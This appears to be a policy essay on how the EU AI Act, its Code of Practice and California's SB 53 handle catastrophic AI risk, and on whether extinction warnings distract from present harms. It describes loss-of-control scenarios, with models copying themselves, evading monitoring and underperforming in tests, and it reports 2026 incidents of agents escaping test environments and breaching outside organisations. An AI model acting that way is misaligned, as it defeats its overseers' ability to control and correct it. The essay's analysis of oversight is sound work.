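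Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote in 2010 that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the probability itself. Their example was the debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times what the expert calculated. A regulator who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction as a Pascal's mugging therefore needs great confidence in the reasons for thinking it so unlikely.

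## Can a law address catastrophic AI risk in specific terms?

Cristianini's fifth premise was that a useful law specifies the dangers and the remedies. He thought the draft AI Act did this and the extinction warnings didn't, and in June 2023 he was largely right about the warnings. Since then, EU lawmakers have written rules for some of the dangers that prompted those warnings, including loss of control over AI models, and California has passed a law on "catastrophic risk". Both laws are specific enough to enforce, but they let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

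### From uses to models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into risk tiers by what people use it for. A general-purpose model can rank job applicants and write poems, so it had no obvious tier. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed negotiators to add rules for such models, and how the issue nearly derailed the law. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments still wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

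In December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Providers of general-purpose models usually have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, because those models may pose a "systemic risk".

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

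Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of risks, including major accidents, easier access to biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists bias and disinformation, but not extinction. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

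Because the meaning of "most advanced" changes over time, the Act also has a numerical test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 such chips reach that total in 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

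Article 55 then gives the provider four duties, as CSET (2025), the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, summarises them:

1. Evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks.
2. Assess and reduce those risks.
3. Track and report serious incidents.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

These duties are binding but brief. The Act itself requires a provider to assess loss of control, but does not specify how to do so or when the result is good enough.

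### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, regulators will presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance some other way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

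The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess. Three are large-scale cyberattacks, the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The fourth is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter names possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

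A company that wants to release a new model first has to write scenarios in which people might lose control of it (Measure 2.2). For example, it might describe a model that manages the company's computers, detects a plan to replace it, and copies itself to a place where staff cannot delete it.

The company then tests whether the model has the abilities and tendencies that the scenario requires (Measure 3.2). It might check whether the model can copy itself, whether it can detect monitoring, and whether it behaves differently when there are no signs of it. The tests must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions would miss unexpected behavior. Testers must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they need enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 working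 days in most cases. Qualified outsiders must also run tests, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has passed, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). It may give ranges, such as a percentage and an amount of damage in euros, but it may also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or simply "moderate".

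Finally, the company compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance (Measure 4.1). The tiers for loss of control must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also add a safety margin for test errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's limit allows the model to evade monitoring in no more than 20% of tests. The model evades it in 16%, and the company adds a margin of five percentage points because the testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, which brings the total to 21%, over the limit. Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It improves the monitoring and repeats the assessment. If the model now evades monitoring in 8% of tests, the total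 is 13%, and the company may release the model after explaining its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

This procedure does not require knowing the probability of extinction. Two experts whose estimates of that probability differ a hundredfold can still agree that the model evaded monitoring in 16% of tests. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

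The Code also largely addresses Cristianini's complaint that nobody had explained what to look out for. The signatories of the 2023 statement had offered neither warning signs nor safeguards. The Code's appendices list warning signs, such as an ability to evade human oversight or to automate AI research, and the chapter describes safeguards, such as filtering a model's output or giving access only to vetted users at first.

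The weak point is the 20%, because the company chooses it. It could have chosen 60% if it could justify that figure. CSET thinks that fixing the limit in advance will at least stop companies from adjusting it just before a release. A company may still rewrite its safety framework, the document that contains the limits, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days. The public will see much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

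The high-risk rules that Cristianini preferred have the same weakness, because the seller of a credit-scoring program also chooses its own thresholds. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so at the end of 2026 the instructions for managing loss of control were arguably more detailed than those for AI used in mortgage decisions.

Carey objects that this arrangement lets the companies that create a systemic risk help define it, and suspects that they will favour risks they can measure with technical tests. As evidence, he cites a draft of the Code that made risks to fundamental rights optional. In the final text, companies must consider discrimination and privacy when they look for further systemic risks, but neither is among the four risks they must always assess. The Code's requirements for the most advanced models are therefore more definite for catastrophic misuse and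 loss of control than for the everyday harms that Cristianini wanted to put first.

Even so, the Code goes beyond what companies did before. Reviews of leading developers cited by CSET found that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk and fewer than half reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities.

### Ebers's objection to "systemic risk"

Ebers thinks politics shaped the Act's tiers more than evidence did, but his objection to the rules on general-purpose models is more fundamental. He argues that the definition of systemic risk covers effects on the EU market or on society but leaves out probability, which the Act's general definition of risk in Article 3(2) includes. A model that people can use for almost anything also has no typical use from which to estimate its dangers. He concludes that these rules have nothing in common with genuine risk-based regulation.

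The wording of the Act gives some support for a reply. Article 3(65) begins by defining systemic risk as "a risk", a term that Article 3(2) defines by probability and severity. On this reading, systemic risk is one kind of risk, and the conditions about scale narrow it further. The Code, published after Ebers wrote, is consistent with this reading. Signatories are asked to interpret doubtful points in the light of Article 3(2), and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate both probability and severity.

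That answers the objection about definitions better than the one about evidence. A company that rates the probability of losing control "unlikely" formally satisfies Article 3(2), but a regulator cannot multiply "unlikely" by a severity of "high" and compare the result with the harm from biased mortgage decisions. Carey similarly criticizes systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, though he still wants governments to regulate the models.

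Ebers is therefore right that the rules cannot rank loss of control against other dangers by expected harm. But the Annex III list of high-risk uses is not based on such a ranking either. Accepting the rules on mortgages while rejecting those on loss of control for lack of numbers would be inconsistent, unless there were some other reason to think loss of control much less likely.

### Is $10^{25}$ operations the right threshold?

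The threshold has critics on both sides. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. Carey put the number for 2025 at around 25.

Ebers and Carey worry more about the models the threshold misses. A smaller model can be as dangerous if its developer trained it better or if someone connects it to a power grid. Ebers adds that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold that would spare two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

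Both sides can be right. Suppose the computation needed to build a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers can match a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations using about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies with larger budgets will train more and more models above the threshold.

The threshold is best defended as only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, but it can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. The Commission may then exempt harmless models, designate dangerous ones and change the threshold. This depends on the Commission keeping up with developments at the frontier, and the drafters complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following them.

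Even with a higher threshold, systemic risk, read literally, would concern only abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its abilities might no longer count as high-impact in three years, when better models have overtaken it. It will be no less dangerous then, and more people will be able to afford to run it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

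The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish companies for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the EU market, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that these companies must address.

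These powers took effect sixteen months before the duties for credit scoring and other high-risk uses were due to start. In December 2026 the Commission could fine a company for failing to assess loss of control, but no authority could yet use the high-risk rules to fine the vendor of a biased mortgage program. Cristianini recommended the opposite order. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties for practical reasons, while the model companies already had their Code. There is no sign that lawmakers thought extinction more urgent. The Act's bans, several of which concern everyday harms, were also enforceable.

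The first test of the new powers came almost at once, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and breached outside organisations. OpenAI's incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's affected three other organisations. The Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

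The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, and those whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, independent testing and how providers monitor their models after release.

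Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was examining the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

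The episode shows that the rules are specific enough for a regulator to ask definite questions. It is weaker evidence that they prevent incidents, because both companies had signed the Code a year earlier. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, believes that the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support to use them.

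### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, since lawmakers had a finished model in mind.

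The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a provider's duties begin with the model's main training run and end only when the provider retires the model. Recital 110 supports this, since it states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. The Code's signatories have also accepted that they should manage risks during development.

These positions are easier to reconcile for a model that a company later sells. The company can hardly produce a proper risk assessment on the day of release without having tested the model earlier, so it makes sense for the duties to begin during development. The positions are harder to reconcile for a model that the company never intends to release. OpenAI itself reported that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

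Andrš argues that even unreleased models may fall under the Act, and another recital, number 97, gives this some support. It exempts a company's own model only if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service, and if nobody's rights are affected. A model that does much of the work of building the next commercial model might fail that test. But recitals guide interpretation and cannot override an article, so a court could still side with the companies.

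Incident reporting raises a similar problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that companies might not have to report future incidents of this kind. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious injuries, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It does not mention hacking as such. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but companies that have not signed it have made no such commitment.

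The research exemption has a sensible purpose, since few people want regulators to supervise every experiment, but it is poorly suited to the risk of losing control of a model. Unlike a biased mortgage program, which harms nobody until a bank uses it, a model that escapes from a laboratory can do damage even if its developer never meant to sell it. The power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use in such a case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, would like regulators to consider measures such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover internal testing, lawmakers will have to amend it to cover incidents like the one that was its first test.

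### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm, including harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight.

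SB 1047 was specific about the dangers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His veto message objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model while leaving out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

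Like Cristianini, Newsom preferred to regulate AI according to its use and was wary of acting on dangers without evidence. But he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His point about smaller models is also an argument for extending the rules to more models, as is Ebers and Carey's criticism of the EU threshold.

A group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice recommended in 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency. That September he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

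1. Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

This threshold of 50 deaths is far below those in most expert surveys of catastrophe. The Delphi panel's example of a catastrophe was more than a million deaths. A low threshold makes the law easier to apply because investigators can count 50 victims. A developer that guards against small disasters may also prevent some larger ones. The definition gives a figure for severity but not for probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

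The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | EU rules on systemic risk | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over $10^{25}$ operations (presumption) | Over $10^{26}$ operations, costing over $100 million | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Smallest harm covered | No figure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
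| Must the developer hold back a dangerous model? | Yes under the Code, by the developer's own criteria | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No general duty |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of the training computation, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, address them and decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

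California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that are never released. It requires large developers to include internal use in their frameworks and to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks that internal use poses. But its reporting rule for loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, so it probably would not have covered breaches like those of the summer of 2026, in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

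SB 53 also omits SB 1047's strongest remedy, a ban on releasing dangerous models. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it may break no rule. The state is relying on journalists, researchers and competitors to notice the weakness, and on the developer to take their criticism seriously.

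## Do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

Cristianini's argument is about which dangers are larger. Many people who share his priorities also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that need action now.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this claim in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), within days of the March letter asking for a pause. "Stochastic Parrots" is the informal name of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people blame machines for what companies do.

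Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave a similar talk in Berlin that June. Meyer (2023) reports in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that she suspected an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that might never arrive. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that meaningful regulation would have to come from demands by the people most at risk of harm (Malay Mail, 2023). Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, complained the same month that science-fiction stories were distracting people from problems they could start solving. In TIME's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she points out that organisations are already using AI, often haphazardly, in ways that can lead to wrongful arrests or housing discrimination.

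Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms depends partly on how likely extinction is, because moving attention from a small danger to a large one is not a distraction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from a popular podcast. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, and the differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, not values. Two people with different forecasts could therefore agree on where attention went and still disagree about whether it was a distraction. Where attention went is a factual question, and the answer may differ for the public, lawmakers and those who fund or do research.

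### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the subject matter would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would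 be.

If extinction warnings distract people, those who read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the main differences between the two groups.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
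| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some are likely to look significant by luck.

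Only the May result of −0.42 fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so if the headlines reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms, the effect was probably small. In every group in June, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

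These experiments are fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures. People can rate two dangers at 8 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a committee has limited time, so working on one bill leaves less time for others. Legislators also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and deadlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise.

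An informal review from late 2023 found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" kept rising after that spring's wave of extinction coverage, and that critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In a statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on most topics, though searches for copyright fell moderately and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by a similar amount. This is weak evidence, because the release of ChatGPT had increased interest in nearly everything about AI, and the model may not have separated that effect from the effect of the warnings.

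### Lawmakers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that extinction talk is already shaping policy. They mention that von der Leyen quoted the May 2023 statement, that Yoshua Bengio chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. They also say the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to US Vice President JD Vance help the existential-risk agenda. Andreessen is an odd example because he had called the people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and warned that the rules they wanted could create a cartel of approved AI companies.

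The other examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. In the months after the May statement, members of the US Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, and President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one about catastrophes. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter, so the paper isn't a neutral source, but these facts are easy to check.

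Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with bias and misinformation better. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do address these harms.

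In the EU, rules for general-purpose models did take up scarce negotiating time, and the dispute over them nearly prevented agreement on the AI Act in late 2023. But that can't all be blamed on extinction warnings. Gebru and colleagues had themselves called for companies to document their models and disclose their training data, and the Act now requires a version of both.

The events of 2026 look more like what the critics feared, since the Commission could enforce the rules on loss of control while those on credit scoring and hiring software were postponed. But nobody has shown that extinction warnings caused the delay. It would help to know whether work on the Code of Practice took officials away from the overdue guidelines on high-risk systems. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned nudification apps, so lawmakers were still acting on present harms.

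A better test would compare many laws over time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they covered each of 24 AI risks, using a scale of 1 to 3. If scores for discrimination fell after May 2023 while scores for dangerous capabilities rose, that would support the distraction claim. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a change of government.

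### Money and researchers

Organisations that work on present harms still received funding in 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants that year to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years they would spend it.

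But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so a slower shift would not yet have been visible. The grants also don't show how much these organisations would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. No comparable tally seems to exist for the years since.

Both sides have far less money than the companies building AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion in funding for generative AI in 2023, about eight times the previous year's total. The $200 million promise is less than 1% of that, even if the philanthropies spent it all in a year. A researcher who might have studied biased hiring software could easily have taken a job at an AI company rather than one studying extinction.

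*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out ways to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are, such as the share of co-authorships that stay within one field and the number of links it takes to connect an author in one field with an author in the other. These measures can show whether people work together, but two fields can be separate without taking researchers from each other. Somebody would have to follow students and researchers as they choose jobs to find out whether safety research attracts people who would otherwise have studied bias.

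### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Some critics go further and say that the companies benefit from the distraction. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says in the institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky* that "regulation today" is what really scares these companies. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, draws on an older argument that technologists' habitual talk of an imminent future excuses them from responsibility for the present. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender object that AI executives' meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023 produced only "toothless voluntary commitments". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis primarily an "ideological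 distraction" from the concentration of computing power.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help write the May statement and collect signatures, reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements with staff could stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company whose strategy was to frighten the public would have little reason to restrict such warnings.

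The claim that extinction talk is a distraction can be useful to companies too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made it in 2023, and Meta later refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Guessing at motives is therefore of little use. The critics have a stronger argument when they object to how much influence executives have over the rules, since the Code lets each company choose how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

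### A false choice?

The American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and existential risks. They want oversight at every stage from a model's design to its fine-tuning after release, a proposal they develop in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal insulting or biased answers, dangerous knowledge and a tendency to behave unpredictably in new situations.

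Tokson and colleagues also argue that fear of catastrophe can win support for AI regulation from people who don't usually worry about privacy or discrimination, and that once a law exists, lawmakers can amend it instead of starting again. The AI Act supports the second point, since negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models to a bill about uses of AI, and lawmakers later added the nudification ban to the finished law. Tokson and colleagues have less support for their claim that there is "little reason to think" that addressing one kind of risk will impede addressing others. The British summit had a limited number of roundtables, so giving more of them to one kind of risk left fewer for others.

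Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. A health system, for example, wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending to measure need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Brauner and Chan fear that the same kind of mistake in a far more capable system could be disastrous.

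The other common cause, competition combined with weak accountability, seems to explain more of the known cases. The facial-recognition software that led to Robert Williams's arrest worked roughly as its makers intended, and the police were careless with the result. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials imposed ruinous penalties because of how they read the law. More obedient AI would not have prevented either case, but someone with the power to check the police or the tax authority might have.

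*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It asks why we shouldn't care about both present harms and extinction risk, and the connections between them. It recommends a coordinated approach to avoid the inefficiency of specialists working separately.

### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, sees a closer connection between present harms and existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

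Her account has four stages. First, something small goes wrong, such as an error in one AI system. The error then spreads to other systems that depend on the first one. Those systems amplify it, much as one mistaken trade can set off a chain of automated selling. Eventually the whole network reaches a tipping point and changes abruptly.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, which leads to resistance and then to more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these, but each makes the others harder to deal with. People who have lost their jobs and distrust the news, for instance, are less likely to cooperate when the power fails.

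*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) anticipated this idea by examining how existing kinds of AI could increase or reduce other existential risks.

If Kasirzadeh is right, preventing a likely harm also slightly reduces the chance of a collapse, so addressing likely harms and addressing existential risk partly overlap. But she gives no probabilities and leaves open where the tipping point might be. Suppose a law against deepfakes cuts the chance of a collapse that kills everyone by 1 in 100 million. That would save 80 lives in expectation, but nobody could check the figure. Societies also recover from shocks, and she acknowledges that local recoveries may occur along the way.

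Her view does not make every present harm urgent, either, since she says that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased mortgage program can wrong thousands of applicants without bringing a country much closer to collapse, whereas mass unemployment or attacks on power grids might bring it closer. A regulator who accepted her account would probably rank cybersecurity above mortgage bias, but most people who want the law to focus on present harms have a different order in mind.

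### Shared measures and shared budgets

Some measures help with both kinds of harm, though rarely in exactly the same form.

| Measure | Against everyday harms | Against catastrophes | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows how often systems fail and whom they hurt | Gives early warning of escapes and misuse | A rule that counts only injuries misses a harmless escape |
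| Independent audits | Compare error rates between groups | Test whether a model can evade monitoring | Auditors need different skills and tests |
| Disclosure of training data | Reveals bias and unlicensed material | Reveals data that could help make weapons | Publishing the details could help attackers |
| Liability for damage | Compensates victims | Encourages caution before release | No company could pay for a large enough disaster |

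Both sides support audits. Raji worked on Gender Shades, which tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified people's gender, and she has also looked for open-source tools that would let outsiders examine products. Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to look for both bias and AI that could escape human control. Incident reporting could also serve both sides. Bastians and Herbosch consider reporting duties particularly valuable in the AI Act because they help regulators enforce the rules on the most advanced models. A record of smaller failures would also help fill the gaps in the data on everyday harms.

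Other measures address only present harms or only existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs, for example because removing biased or toxic material from training data could do little about existential risk. Testing whether a model can copy itself will not help a woman if a biased program has rejected her mortgage application. Brauner and Chan also accept that the two aims sometimes require different work.

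Suppose an authority has 30 specialists and needs 10 to run a shared reporting system. If it assigns 12 of the others to audit lenders and employers, 8 remain to test advanced models, and each extra tester means one fewer auditor. The shared system saves staff, but the authority must still decide how to divide the remaining 20.

The AI Office faces a version of this problem in dividing its staff. It had 145 people in July 2026. If it gave its safety unit the 100 that the Code's drafters wanted and hired no one, 45 would be left for everything else. National authorities are responsible for most checks on credit scoring and hiring software, so adding a tester in Brussels need not leave them with fewer inspectors. But they and the AI Office may well be trying to hire the same people.
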